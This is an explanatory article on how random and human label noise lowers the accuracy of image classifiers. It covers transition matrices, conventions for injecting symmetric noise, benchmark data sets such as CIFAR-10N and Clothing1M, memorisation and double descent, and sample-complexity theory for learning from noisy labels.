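# Training classifiers on wrong labels: how random label noise lowers accuracy and which defences work

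## What label noise is and how it is described

Label noise is the presence of wrong class labels in a data set. It is a concern mainly in supervised learning, in which a program learns to sort inputs into classes by studying labelled examples. If enough photographs of wolves are labelled "dog", the program usually gets worse at telling dogs from wolves. Most large data sets contain some wrong labels, because careful labelling takes time and money and cheaper methods produce mistakes. *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2020) cites reported shares of wrong labels in real data sets ranging from 8.0% to 38.5%.

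Crowd workers do much of the cheap labelling. For *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk marketplace a base rate of three cents for every ten pictures to label a well-known image collection. Other labels involve no human judgement of the image. In *DivideMix*, Li, Socher and Hoi (2020) mention search engines, where the query becomes the label of whatever it returns, as well as tags on social media pictures and the output of other models. Expertise helps only up to a point, because specialists also find some inputs, including medical images, hard to classify and may reasonably disagree. Some images fit more than one class.

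Methods for handling honest or accidental label errors assume that nobody chose the errors for their effect, so their guarantees don't hold when an attacker flips particular labels to damage a model.

### How a classifier learns from labels

A classifier takes an input, such as an image, and returns one of K classes. Most current classifiers are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on many adjustable values called parameters. The developer fits the parameters to a training set, then measures accuracy on a test set of examples not used in the fitting.

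For each input, the network computes one score per class. The softmax function converts these scores z into probabilities by dividing exp(z_y) for each class y by the sum of exp(z_k) over all K classes. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Cross-entropy, the standard training loss, is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gives to the label. If the label is the top-scoring class, the loss is 0.41. If an annotator has mistakenly chosen the lowest-scoring class, the loss is 2.41, and the example changes the network's weights much more than it would have with its correct label.

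Training by gradient descent means lowering the average loss in small steps. At each step, the computer takes a small batch of training examples, works out which direction of change in each parameter would reduce the loss on that batch, and moves every parameter slightly in that direction. One pass through the whole training set is an epoch. With 50,000 training images and batches of 128, an epoch takes 391 steps. Training usually lasts for many epochs. In *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks*, Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère (2026) ran 120 on one standard image set and 200 on another. Each wrong label therefore affects the network repeatedly, and a large network can end up memorising it, that is, fitting the individual error along with the real pattern.

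Wrong labels also make a classifier's accuracy harder to measure. Clean accuracy is the share of predictions that match the true labels, while noisy accuracy is the share that match the given labels, including the wrong ones. Toner and Storkey (2024) illustrate the difference in *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* with eight pictures from a web search for chihuahuas, all labelled as chihuahuas although four show muffins. A classifier that identifies every picture correctly has a clean accuracy of 100% and a noisy accuracy of 50%.

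### The noise rate and the transition matrix

The noise rate, η, is the share of labels that are wrong. It doesn't show which classes are mislabelled or which wrong labels they get, so researchers also use a transition matrix, T. Its entry in row i and column j, T_ij, is the probability that an example of true class i has the label j. The diagonal entries are the probabilities of a correct label, and each row sums to 1.

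In symmetric noise, a wrong label is equally likely to be any of the other classes. The diagonal entries are then 1 − η and all the others η/(K − 1). With three classes:

| True class | Label 1 | Label 2 | Label 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 − η | η/2 | η/2 |
| 2 | η/2 | 1 − η | η/2 |
| 3 | η/2 | η/2 | 1 − η |

In class-dependent noise, which many papers call asymmetric, the chance and direction of an error depend on the true class. A simple artificial case is circular noise, in which every error moves an example to the next class and the last class wraps round to the first:

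| True class | Label 1 | Label 2 | Label 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 − η | η | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 − η | η |
| 3 | η | 0 | 1 − η |

The matrix also gives the probability of each label for a particular input. For label j, this is the sum, over all true classes i, of T_ij times the probability that the input belongs to class i. Suppose the classes are cat, dog and fox, the noise is symmetric with η = 0.3, and an image has probability 0.9 of being a cat, 0.1 of being a dog and 0 of being a fox. The label is then "cat" with probability 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.15 = 0.645, "dog" with probability 0.205, and "fox", which is certainly wrong, with probability 0.15.

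Notation varies between papers, which can cause mistakes. Toner and Storkey print the matrix the other way round, with true classes in the columns. A reader can often tell which layout is used by checking whether the rows or the columns add up to 1, but not for the two matrices above, where both do. In *Label Noise Types and Their Effects on Deep Learning* (2020), p is the probability that a label stays correct, so a high p means little noise.

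Experimenters who want somewhat realistic class-dependent noise change labels to those of similar classes. In the usual scheme for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, some trucks are labelled as automobiles, some birds as planes, some deer as horses, some cats as dogs and some dogs as cats (Kim, Yim and colleagues, 2019, *NLNL*). Only these five classes lose labels, so a flip probability of 40% within them makes 20% of all labels wrong, although papers commonly report the setting as "40% asymmetric noise". The flip probability seldom exceeds 40% because, as Li and colleagues point out, some classes become impossible to tell apart beyond 50%. At exactly 50%, half the cats and half the dogs carry the label "cat", so the labels no longer help to distinguish them. *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* (2026) describes a more recent method, with noise rates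 from 10% to 50%, in which the wrong class depends on the confusions of a trained reference classifier.

Even a well-chosen matrix assigns the same error probabilities to every example in a class. Real annotators make more mistakes on some examples than on others, such as sports cars that look like classic cars. This kind of noise is called instance-dependent because the chance of an error depends on the individual example as well as its class, so T becomes a function T(x) of the input x. It takes more work to simulate. One approach in *Label Noise Types and Their Effects on Deep Learning* is to train a network, train a second one partly on the softened probabilities of the first, and flip the labels of the examples that the second does not clearly separate from another class.

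Human errors are probably of this kind. Wei and colleagues compared their crowd workers' labels with class-dependent noise, using inspection and statistical tests, and found that the errors varied with the image in a way that a single matrix could not reproduce. A single matrix still captured part of the pattern, since workers confused trucks with automobiles far more often than other pairs, and animals mostly with other animals.

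The matrix T has rows only for the K known classes, so it cannot describe an example that belongs to none of them, such as a car returned by a web search for "jaguar" when the data set has only animals. *A Survey on Deep Learning with Noisy Labels* (2020) calls this open-set noise, and uses closed-set noise for mislabelled examples whose true class is a known one. Relabelling cannot repair an open-set example, because none of the known classes is correct for it.

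### Two conventions for symmetric noise

Symmetric noise is the most common test in the literature because it is easy to inject into a clean data set. Unfortunately, there are two ways to inject it, and papers use the same percentage for both.

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues replaced each label, with probability p, by a class drawn at random from all K. One draw in K returns the true class, so only p(K − 1)/K of the labels end up wrong. If the draw excludes the true class, the noise rate equals p. Kim and colleagues call these two versions "symm-inc" and "symm-exc", for including and excluding the true label. In *Beyond Synthetic Noise* (2020), Jiang, Huang and colleagues excluded the true class because p is then the exact noise level for any number of classes.

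With ten classes, the conversion from an all-class redraw to a noise rate is a multiplication by 0.9:

| Probability p of redrawing from all classes | Noise rate, K = 10 | Noise rate, K = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 18% | 19.8% |
| 40% | 36% | 39.6% |
| 50% | 45% | 49.5% |
| 80% | 72% | 79.2% |
| 90% | 81% | 89.1% |

Conversely, dividing the noise rate by 0.9 gives p, the share of labels redrawn, so a noise rate of 40% corresponds to redrawing 44.4% of the labels. When p reaches 100%, 90% of the labels are wrong and the rest are right by chance, so there is nothing to learn from them.

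*Noisy Label Processing for Classification* (Li and Zhu, 2024) and *A Survey on Deep Learning with Noisy Labels* both give an incorrect formula for the all-class version. Their formula assigns probability p/(K − 1) to each class, including the true one, but those K probabilities add up to more than p. The correct value is p/K for each wrong class and 1 − p + p/K for the true one.

The choice of convention usually matters little at low noise, but at high noise it can affect accuracy much more than the choice of method. Li and colleagues tested their method, DivideMix, at a nominal 80% under both conventions. On CIFAR-10 it reached 93.2% accuracy when the redraw could return the true class and 79.8% when it could not. On CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes, the two results were 60.2% and 60.0%. This is probably because a nominal 80% means either 72% or 80% of labels are wrong with ten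 classes, while the two noise rates are nearly the same with a hundred classes (see the table above). A comparison of published accuracies at "80% symmetric noise" on CIFAR-10 is therefore of little use unless the reader knows which convention each paper followed.

### The benchmark data sets

CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 each contain 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. CIFAR-10 has ten classes of vehicles and animals. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes in 20 broader groups, with 500 training images per class. Experimenters treat the original labels as true and corrupt a chosen fraction of the training labels, so they know which ones are wrong. They keep the test set clean.

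Wei and colleagues built CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N by replacing the training labels of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with labels from paid crowd workers. Three workers labelled each CIFAR-10 image. The "aggregate" version of CIFAR-10N uses their majority vote, and 9.03% of its labels are wrong. Three "random" versions each use one worker's answer per image, with 17.23%, 18.12% and 17.64% wrong. The "worst" version uses a wrong answer wherever at least one of the three workers gave one, so 40.21% of its labels are wrong. This version is deliberately hard, and its error rate is a poor guide to how often an ordinary worker errs. CIFAR-100N has one worker's label per image. Of these labels, 40.20% are wrong, and 25.60% fall outside even the correct broader group of classes.

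*Learning from Massive Noisy Labeled Data for Image Classification* (Xiao, Xia and colleagues, 2015) introduced Clothing1M, a dataset of about one million training images from shopping websites in 14 classes of garment. An image was labelled with a class name if the text around it contained that name and none of the other 13. Li and Zhu put the share of wrong labels at about 38.5%. A separate, much smaller portion has labels that people checked by hand, including 10,526 test images.

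WebVision is larger, with more than 2.4 million images according to *WebVision Database* (2017). The collectors found about 1 million on Google and 1.4 million on Flickr by searching for the 1,000 concepts of ImageNet, a standard image recognition benchmark. Many experiments use only the first 50 classes of the Google part. Estimates of WebVision's noise rate are around 20%, but nobody has checked the training labels one by one, and Jiang and colleagues treat the true figure as unknown.

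Jiang and colleagues built controlled web-label sets to address that uncertainty. They collected images by web search for the classes of two existing sets, Mini-ImageNet (100 classes of everyday objects and animals) and Stanford Cars (196 car models). Three to five people judged whether each label was correct, giving about 800,000 judgements on 212,588 images. The researchers then replaced a chosen share of the original training images with wrongly labelled web images, at ten levels from 0% to 80%. The resulting sets, Red Mini-ImageNet and Red Stanford Cars, have real errors at a known rate. These errors differ from injected symmetric noise, which the researchers call "blue", because the wrong images often resemble the class whose label they carry, and many belong to no class in the set.

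## How much accuracy wrong labels cost

### Networks can fit every wrong label

Much of the later work on label noise starts from an experiment by Zhang and colleagues, who tested whether an ordinary image network could fit labels unrelated to the images. They replaced between 0% and 100% of the CIFAR-10 training labels with randomly drawn classes, then trained standard networks on each version until training converged, using the same settings as for the true labels.

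The networks fitted the training set perfectly, including the wrong labels, at every level of corruption. Test error rose steadily with the corruption and approached 90%, the error rate of random guessing among ten classes. A small version of Google's Inception network, trained without any precautions against overfitting, reached 85.75% test accuracy with the true labels. With fully random labels, it still reached 100% accuracy on the training set but only 9.78% on the test set. On ImageNet, a larger Inception network learned 95.2% of about a million random labels across 1,000 classes.

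This is less surprising given how many parameters the network has. The small Inception network has about 1.65 million parameters for 50,000 training images. Zhang and colleagues proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d parameters can produce any labelling of n examples with d input values each. For CIFAR-10, where each image has 3,072 input values, that is 103,072 parameters, about a sixteenth of what Inception has. The proof shows only that suitable parameter values exist, but in the experiment gradient descent found them.

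Ordinary precautions against overfitting did not reliably prevent the memorisation. Weight decay, which penalises large parameter values, stopped a variant of the older network AlexNet from converging on random labels, but Inception and some simpler networks still fitted them. Training on random labels took longer, but only by a small constant factor. A developer who watched only the training accuracy would therefore see little sign of a problem.

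### The peak and the decline

Networks fit correct labels faster than wrong ones. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) replaced 20% to 80% of the training labels in CIFAR-10 and in MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, and tracked accuracy during training. Accuracy on held-out images with true labels peaked before the network had fitted much of the noisy training set, then fell as the network fitted the wrong labels.

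The explanation is that correct labels share patterns and random errors do not. Thousands of truck pictures have wheels and a boxy outline, and each correct label pushes the network's parameters towards the same association. A truck with the random label "frog" has no such support, so the network can fit it only by using details peculiar to that one picture, which takes more training. Two further measurements by Arpit and colleagues support this account:

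- They trained a network for a single epoch from 100 different random starting points. With real data, many examples came out right in nearly every run and others came out wrong in nearly every run, which suggests that some examples fit a common pattern and others do not. With random data the examples differed much less.
- They counted how many images had a near-identical neighbour, different by an amount too small for a person to notice, to which the network gave another class. This share rose greatly as the network moved from fitting real patterns to fitting noise, so the boundaries between its classes had become more convoluted.

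Ketha and Ramaswamy (2025), in *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a fully connected network on MNIST after redrawing 80% of the labels, which made about 72% of all labels wrong. The network's test accuracy peaked above 90% during training but fell to 34% by the end.

They also found that much of the lost ability was still inside the network. For each class, they computed the subspace that captured 99% of the variation in one hidden layer's outputs for the training images with that label. They assigned each test image to the class whose subspace made the smallest angle with the image's own output. On the later layers of the MNIST network, this rule classified over 80% of test images correctly, even though it used the same corrupted labels as the network. In every case they tried with partly corrupted labels, except for one network at the lowest noise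 level, applying the rule to at least one layer gave higher accuracy than the fully trained network. Memorisation thus seems to do much of its damage in the last step, where the network turns internal features into a class. However, on MNIST the rule recovered about as much accuracy as stopping training at the peak would have preserved, and its advantage was smaller in absolute terms on harder image sets.

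### Adding wrong labels without removing correct ones

*Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (Rolnick, Veit and colleagues, 2017) reports results that seem at first to contradict the findings above. Networks reached about 91% accuracy on MNIST with 100 randomly labelled examples for every correctly labelled one, 85% on CIFAR-10 with ten, and over 70% on ImageNet with five. The ImageNet figure counts a prediction as right if the true class was among the network's five highest-scoring classes.

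The difference lies in how they made the noise. Zhang and colleagues replaced correct labels, so more noise also meant fewer correct labels. Rolnick and colleagues kept all the correct labels and added noisy ones. On CIFAR-10, redrawing 90% of the labels at random makes 81% of all labels wrong and leaves only 5,000 untouched. Adding ten random labels to each correct one makes about 82% of all labels wrong but keeps all 50,000 original labels.

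A classifier can still learn the correct classes when random labels far outnumber correct ones, because the true class remains the most likely label. With α random labels for every correct one and m classes, a label matches the true class with probability (1 + α/m)/(1 + α) and any particular other class with probability (α/m)/(1 + α). For MNIST, which has 10 classes, these are 11/101 and 10/101 when α = 100, so the true class leads by just under one percentage point. Average cross-entropy is lowest when the network's predicted probabilities equal these label probabilities, so the best possible fit still ranks the true class first.

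That argument concerns an average over unlimited data. In a real batch of 128 examples, the random labels cancel only roughly, and the remaining noise can outweigh a lead of one point. Rolnick and colleagues therefore describe label noise as reducing the effective batch size. They found that larger batches made training more robust. When they simulated an infinitely large batch by training on the exact average of the noisy loss, accuracy did not fall as α grew. The best learning rate fell as the noise rose. They chose the rate separately at each noise level, whereas Zhang and colleagues did not adjust their settings, which probably explains some of the difference in results.

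The amount of correct data matters more than either setting. On MNIST, a network needed about 2,000 correct labels to reach 90% accuracy when each came with ten random labels, and about 10,000 when each came with fifty. The number of correct labels needed grew slightly faster than the ratio of noisy to correct labels, and the total training set grew much faster, from 22,000 examples to 510,000. For the same quantity of data, correct labels always did better than noisy ones.

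The noisy examples were copies of the correctly labelled images, so the same picture appeared many times with conflicting labels, and no network could have memorised them all. Because this might have made the task too easy, Rolnick and colleagues also tested a small part of MNIST with the random labels given to fresh images instead. The results were essentially the same.

They also found that, with 20 noisy labels per correct one on MNIST, it made little difference whether the errors favoured easily confused digits or arbitrary ones, as long as the correct label was still the most common by at least a small margin. The source of the images mattered more. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell only about half as much when the noisy examples were CIFAR-100 pictures with random CIFAR-10 labels as when they were mislabelled CIFAR-10 pictures. Images of pure static did not lower accuracy at any noise level.

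### Network size and double descent

In the dilution experiments, larger networks coped better with wrong labels than small ones, even though small networks have less room to memorise them. With 100 random labels per correct one on MNIST, a single-layer perceptron, the simplest network tested, fell to 40% accuracy, against 91% for a four-layer convolutional network. On CIFAR-10, a 101-layer network lost accuracy more slowly than networks of four or six layers. Arpit and colleagues also found that larger networks were needed for noisy versions of MNIST, although they saw no relationship between size and accuracy on CIFAR-10 with random labels.

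Accuracy does not always improve steadily with network size, however. Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, trained networks of many widths and found that test error first fell, then rose to a peak, then fell again. The peak came near the size at which a network could only just fit the whole training set, and label noise made it much higher. Their explanation is that a network of this size has almost no freedom in how it fits the data, so fitting the wrong labels distorts its predictions on other inputs too. A much larger network has many ways to fit the same labels exactly, and training tends to find one in which each wrong label does less damage to other predictions.

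Test error can follow a similar curve over training time as well as over network size. It may rise while the network is fitting the wrong labels, then fall again if training continues. Ketha and Ramaswamy cite a theoretical model in which moderate label noise produces this late improvement in smaller networks. A network that has just reached perfect training accuracy on noisy labels may therefore be close to its worst test accuracy. Using a larger network or training for much longer may improve it, but won't necessarily restore the accuracy at the earlier peak.

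### Errors from web searches

Jiang and colleagues prepared symmetric noise at the same ten levels as the controlled web sets described in the previous section, so random relabelling can be compared directly with real search errors. The web version swaps the image and keeps the label, while the symmetric version keeps the image and changes the label. At each level, both lose the same share of correct examples.

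The table gives clean test accuracy for ordinary training from scratch. The first figure in each cell is the highest accuracy reached during training, and the second is the accuracy at the end.

| Wrong labels | Mini-ImageNet, symmetric | Mini-ImageNet, web | Stanford Cars, symmetric | Stanford Cars, web |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 73.1 / 72.8 | 70.9 / 68.5 | 90.5 / 89.9 | 90.8 / 90.8 |
| 20% | 63.0 / 58.0 | 68.3 / 60.3 | 69.9 / 69.0 | 84.9 / 84.7 |
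| 40% | 56.9 / 43.5 | 64.5 / 54.7 | 40.4 / 37.2 | 77.4 / 76.9 |
| 60% | 44.6 / 26.0 | 57.6 / 49.0 | 9.1 / 6.8 | 66.2 / 66.2 |
| 80% | 25.9 / 14.0 | 48.8 / 39.8 | 3.1 / 1.3 | 43.3 / 43.0 |

Web errors did far less harm than symmetric noise. The gap was widest on Stanford Cars, which has only about 42 training images per class. The network still identified two cars in three with 60% web errors, but fewer than one in ten with 60% symmetric noise. Jiang and colleagues suggest that web errors are milder because the wrong images resemble the right ones. To check whether the result came from mixing web pictures with the original photographs, they also built the sets from web images alone. Final accuracy still varied less than half as much across noise levels as it did under symmetric noise.

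Accuracy also fell less after its peak with web errors. On Stanford Cars, a network trained from scratch with these errors never lost more than half a point after its peak, so stopping early would have gained almost nothing. Jiang and colleagues conclude that networks may not learn general patterns first when the errors come from the web. Their Mini-ImageNet results are less clear, because the network trained with 40% web errors still lost almost ten points after its peak, compared with 13 for symmetric noise.

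Web errors lowered accuracy less than symmetric noise did, but the defences available in 2020 also did less to restore it. MentorMix, proposed by Jiang and colleagues, favours examples with a low loss and trains on blends of two images and their labels. On Mini-ImageNet at 50% noise, it raised peak accuracy by 16.3 points under symmetric noise but by only 2.4 points under web noise. The type of noise also changed which method did best. On Stanford Cars with web errors, dropout, an older technique that switches off random parts of the network during training, averaged 84.1% across the ten noise levels, compared with 83.6% for MentorMix. With symmetric noise, MentorMix was ahead by about five points. A likely reason is that a mislabelled web image that resembles its label's class has a fairly low loss, so a method that looks for high losses tends to miss it.

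Starting from a network trained on ImageNet helped much more. With ordinary training on Mini-ImageNet, peak accuracy averaged over the ten noise levels was 58.3% from scratch and 82.3% from the pretrained network under symmetric noise. Under web noise the averages were 64.9% and 81.6%. These gains overstate the benefit of pretraining, because Mini-ImageNet's classes come from ImageNet, so the pretrained network had already learned them from clean labels. Stanford Cars is a fairer test, and there the averages rose from 53.8% to 70.0% under symmetric noise and from 77.7% to 82.4% under web noise. Among seven pretrained networks, those with higher ImageNet accuracy generally did better on the noisy sets, with correlations of 0.91 and 0.88 on the two web-labelled sets. Jiang and colleagues found no such correlation when they trained the same designs from scratch.

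Developers still need to watch for the decline when they use a pretrained network. At 80% symmetric noise on Mini-ImageNet, the pretrained network peaked at 76.1% and finished at 19.7%. All the peak figures are somewhat optimistic, because the researchers used clean validation images to find the peak and choose the best settings, and a developer with noisy data may not have such images.

### Errors by human annotators

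Human labelling errors appear to lower accuracy more than artificial ones in experiments by Wei and colleagues, who trained the same network with plain cross-entropy on the original CIFAR labels and on labels from crowd workers. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 92.9% with the original labels, 87.8% with the majority vote of three workers, between 85.0% and 86.5% with one worker's answers, and 77.7% with the deliberately bad "worst" set. On CIFAR-100, accuracy fell from 76.7% with the original labels to 55.5% with the crowd workers' labels.

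To find out what was special about the human errors, they also generated artificial noise with the same transition matrix, so that each class was mistaken for each other class as often as in the human labels. On CIFAR-10, the network was four to nine points more accurate with the artificial noise on all five label sets. On the worst set, the human errors lowered accuracy by 15 points and the artificial ones by about six. On CIFAR-100, the gap was only 1.2 points.

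Wei and colleagues then measured memorisation, counting an image as memorised once the network gave some class a probability above 95%. Networks memorised mislabelled images more readily when people had made the errors. Wei and colleagues attribute this to people tending to mislabel ambiguous or misleading images. For example, if 30 of 100 cat pictures are labelled "dog" at random, every kind of cat is still mostly labelled "cat". But if all 30 errors fall among 40 cats that look like dogs, three quarters of those 40 are labelled "dog", which gives the network a consistent but wrong pattern to learn.

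This is compatible with the mildness of web errors because the two studies used different kinds of artificial noise for comparison. Jiang and colleagues compared web errors with symmetric noise, which scatters labels over all the classes. Wei and colleagues compared human errors with artificial noise that had the same confusions between classes, so their comparison isolates the effect of which images people get wrong. The mislabelled images also differ. Many of those from the web belong to none of the classes, such as a fly labelled "ladybug". The test set has no flies, so a network that learns this mistake loses little accuracy. The mislabelled CIFAR images, by contrast, show classes that are in the test set. This explanation fits the finding by Rolnick and colleagues that images from another data set do only about half the harm.

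### The loss in recent comparisons

Two recent papers on new loss functions include plain cross-entropy as a baseline, which shows how much wrong labels lower accuracy under ordinary training. *Learning to Forget with Information Divergence Reweighted Objectives for Noisy Labels* (Birrell and Ebrahimi, 2025) reports accuracy after the last epoch and takes its baseline figures from an earlier paper. Lemire Paquin and colleagues (2026) ran their own baselines and tuned the weight decay for each loss function. The table shows percentage accuracy on correctly labelled test data after training with symmetric label noise.

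| Noise | CIFAR-10, Birrell and Ebrahimi | CIFAR-10, Lemire Paquin and colleagues | CIFAR-100, Birrell and Ebrahimi | CIFAR-100, Lemire Paquin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90.5 | 93.5 | 70.8 | 77.3 |
| 20% | 75.5 | not tested | 56.2 | not tested |
| 40% | 58.5 | 69.7 | 39.3 | 47.8 |
| 60% | 39.2 | 51.9 | 22.4 | 29.0 |
| 80% | 19.0 | 32.6 | 7.3 | 14.7 |

For CIFAR-10, multiplying the clean accuracy by the share of correct labels gives an estimate within about four points of each 2025 figure. At 40% noise, for example, the estimate is 90.5 × 0.6 = 54.3%, and the measured accuracy is 58.5%. This is roughly what would happen if a fully trained network mislabelled new images about as often as the annotators mislabelled the training images. The estimate is too low for the 2026 CIFAR-10 figures, probably in part because of the tuned weight decay, and too high for the 2025 CIFAR-100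 figures at high noise.

Other training choices also change the baseline accuracy. Lemire Paquin and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-100 runs, but held the learning rate constant and cut it to a tenth near the end instead of lowering it gradually. At 80% noise, accuracy with plain cross-entropy rose from 14.7% to 21.7%, while accuracy with clean labels fell by about two points. When a new method beats cross-entropy by a few points at high noise, some of that gain may therefore come from the training schedule.

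Which wrong class the labels were changed to made little difference to final accuracy. Birrell and Ebrahimi report 75.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 40% class-dependent noise, which makes only 20% of all labels wrong, and 75.5% with 20% symmetric noise. On CIFAR-100, their class-dependent noise affects every class, moving labels to the next class within the same broader group, so 40% of all labels are wrong. Accuracy was 41.2%, close to the 39.3% under 40% symmetric noise.

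## When the noise can be ignored

The simplest way to train on noisy data is to treat every label as correct. The classifier then learns the probabilities of the noisy labels rather than those of the true classes, but it only has to pick the most likely class. If the most likely noisy label matches the most likely true class for every input, the best classifier for the noisy data is also the best one for clean data, and a learner with enough examples can ignore the noise.

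### How symmetric noise changes the class probabilities

Suppose an input belongs to class j with probability p, and symmetric noise makes a share η of the labels wrong. The label may be j because the input belongs to j and kept its label, which has probability (1 − η)p. It may also be j because the input belongs to another class and an error turned its label into j, which has probability (1 − p)η/(K − 1). The sum is the probability of seeing the label j:

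q = (1 − ηK/(K − 1)) p + η/(K − 1)

Symmetric noise thus multiplies every class probability by 1 − ηK/(K − 1) and adds the same constant to each. The constant cancels when two classes are compared, so the top class's lead over any other is multiplied by the same factor. The order of the classes stays the same until this factor reaches zero, at a noise rate of (K − 1)/K, which is 50% for two classes and 90% for ten.

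With ten classes, the most likely label's lead over the others shrinks to 0.56 of its original size at 40% noise and to 0.11 at 80%. At 80% noise, pictures that certainly show trucks carry the label "truck" 20% of the time and each of the nine wrong labels about 8.9% of the time, so the correct label is still the most common.

### The cost in extra examples

A smaller lead takes more examples to detect. Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, calculated how many are needed for two classes. Their learner chooses from N candidate rules, one of which is correct, and picks the one that disagrees with the fewest labels. Each label is flipped independently with probability η < 1/2.

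A rule that is wrong on a share d of inputs disagrees with a label when exactly one of the two is wrong. This happens at rate d(1 − η) + (1 − d)η = η + d(1 − 2η), where η is the share of labels that are wrong. The correct rule disagrees at rate η, so any rule with an error above ε disagrees more often by at least ε(1 − 2η). Telling apart two rates that differ by g takes on the order of 1/g² examples, so the number of examples needed grows with the noise as 1/(1 − 2η)².

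By this argument, (2/(ε²(1 − 2η)²)) ln(2N/δ) examples are enough to find a rule with an error of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. With 1,000 candidate rules, a tolerated error of 20% and 98% confidence, this is about 900 examples at 10% noise and about 14,400 at 40%. The learner does not need to know η in advance, because the lowest disagreement rate among the rules is an estimate of it.

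The result also extends to infinite sets of rules, if their capacity is limited. For two classes the usual measure of capacity is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the rules can label in every possible way. *Randomized Hypotheses and Minimum Disagreement Hypothesis for Learning with Noise* shows that, for a class of VC dimension d, a number of examples of order d/(εΔ²) is enough, up to logarithmic factors, where Δ is the distance of the noise rate from one half. No method can succeed with far fewer. Since 1 − 2η equals 2Δ, this number depends on the noise in the same way as before. A recent survey chapter, *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026), also covers noise in which an adversary sets the corrupted labels. If some rule in the class is correct, minimising disagreements is no harder with this noise than with random flips.

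All these guarantees apply to the rule with the fewest disagreements, which the learner may be unable to find. Angluin and Laird proved that finding this rule is NP-complete, and so probably infeasible for large problems, even when each rule only checks whether certain yes-or-no features are all present.

### Relative signal strength

Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, extended the theory to any number of classes and to errors that depend on the individual input. They measure the effect of the noise at an input x by its relative signal strength. Write p for the true class probabilities at x and q for the label probabilities. For each class j, divide the lead of the top label over j by the lead of the top true class over j, and take the smallest of these ratios:

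M(x) = min over j of (max q − q_j) / (max p − p_j)

Suppose there are three classes and an input certainly belongs to the second. If its noisy label probabilities are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, the strength is (0.6 − 0.3)/(1 − 0) = 0.3. If the noise makes a different class the most likely, the strength is 0. Under symmetric noise, the strength is 1 − ηK/(K − 1) at every input where the classes are not all tied. The strength can exceed 1 when noise makes an ambiguous input look clearer than it is.

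Let w be the share of inputs where the strength is κ or less, and n the number of training examples. Zhu and colleagues compare a classifier's clean error with the lowest error that any classifier could achieve. They proved that every method trained only on noisy labels has, in the worst case, an excess error of at least

((K − 1)/K) w + a term of order 1/(κ√n)

The first part comes from inputs whose labels carry no information about the true class. A learner can only guess on these inputs, and a guess among K classes is wrong with probability (K − 1)/K. The second part is the usual statistical error, multiplied by 1/κ because the signal is weaker.

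A learner who ignores the noise nearly matches this limit. Its excess error is at most w plus a term of order (1/κ)√(V/n), up to logarithmic factors, where V is the Natarajan dimension, a version of the VC dimension for more than two classes. Wherever the strength is above κ, the loss from choosing a wrong class under the true probabilities is, by definition, at most 1/κ times the loss under the label probabilities. Excess error on noisy labels therefore grows by at most a factor of 1/κ on clean ones. The remaining share w adds at most w to the excess error, even if the learner is always wrong there.

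For symmetric noise below the threshold, w is zero for any κ just below the common strength, so only the statistical term remains. To hold that term constant, n must grow as 1/κ², which for two classes is the factor 1/(1 − 2η)² from Angluin and Laird. Each cell below gives the share of the lead that remains, then the number of examples needed as a multiple of the number needed with clean labels.

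| Wrong labels | 2 classes | 10 classes | 100 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.60 / 2.8 | 0.78 / 1.7 | 0.80 / 1.6 |
| 40% | 0.20 / 25 | 0.56 / 3.2 | 0.60 / 2.8 |
| 60% | order reversed | 0.33 / 9 | 0.39 / 6.4 |
| 80% | order reversed | 0.11 / 81 | 0.19 / 27 |

With ten classes, reaching the same accuracy thus takes about three times as many examples at 40% noise and 81 times as many at 80%. Because this multiple rises steeply near the threshold, the method of injecting noise also matters. If 80% noise means redrawing 80% of the labels from all ten classes, 0.2 of the lead survives and the multiple is 25 instead of 81.

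The dilution experiments by Rolnick and colleagues allow a rough check of the law. With α random labels for every correct one, 1/(1 + α) of the lead survives, so the whole training set should grow as (1 + α)² and the number of correct labels as 1 + α. Between α = 10 and α = 50, the predicted increase in correct labels is 51/11, or 4.6 times. The measured increase on MNIST was about 5 times, so the law is close but slightly underestimates the increase. This check only compares very noisy data sets with each other, so it doesn't test the step from clean labels to noisy ones. For that step, the multiples in the table describe worst cases, and easy data may need smaller ones.

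### Noise that changes the most likely class

Zhu and colleagues also determined exactly which transition matrices leave the best classifier unchanged. The answer depends on whether the inputs are ambiguous.

If every input has only one possible true class, the condition only requires the diagonal entry in each row of T(x) to be larger than each of the others, so that the correct label is the most common one for that class. The errors can otherwise be concentrated in any class and vary from input to input. With ten classes, the condition can hold at overall noise rates approaching 90%.

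Symmetric noise below the threshold is the only kind that leaves the best classifier unchanged for every possible distribution of the data when inputs may be ambiguous. The noise rate may differ between inputs, but at each input the errors must be spread evenly over the wrong classes. Uneven errors favour some classes and can change which class is most likely when two are nearly tied.

The usual class-dependent noise for CIFAR-10 relabels 40% of trucks as automobiles and leaves automobile labels unchanged. Clear pictures of trucks are still labelled "truck" 60% of the time. But a blurred picture that has a 0.8 probability of being a truck and a 0.2 probability of being an automobile is labelled "truck" with probability 0.48 and "automobile" with probability 0.52. The noise makes "automobile" the more likely label for every picture whose probability of being a truck is between 0.5 and 0.83,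 and more data only makes the learner more certain of the wrong answer.

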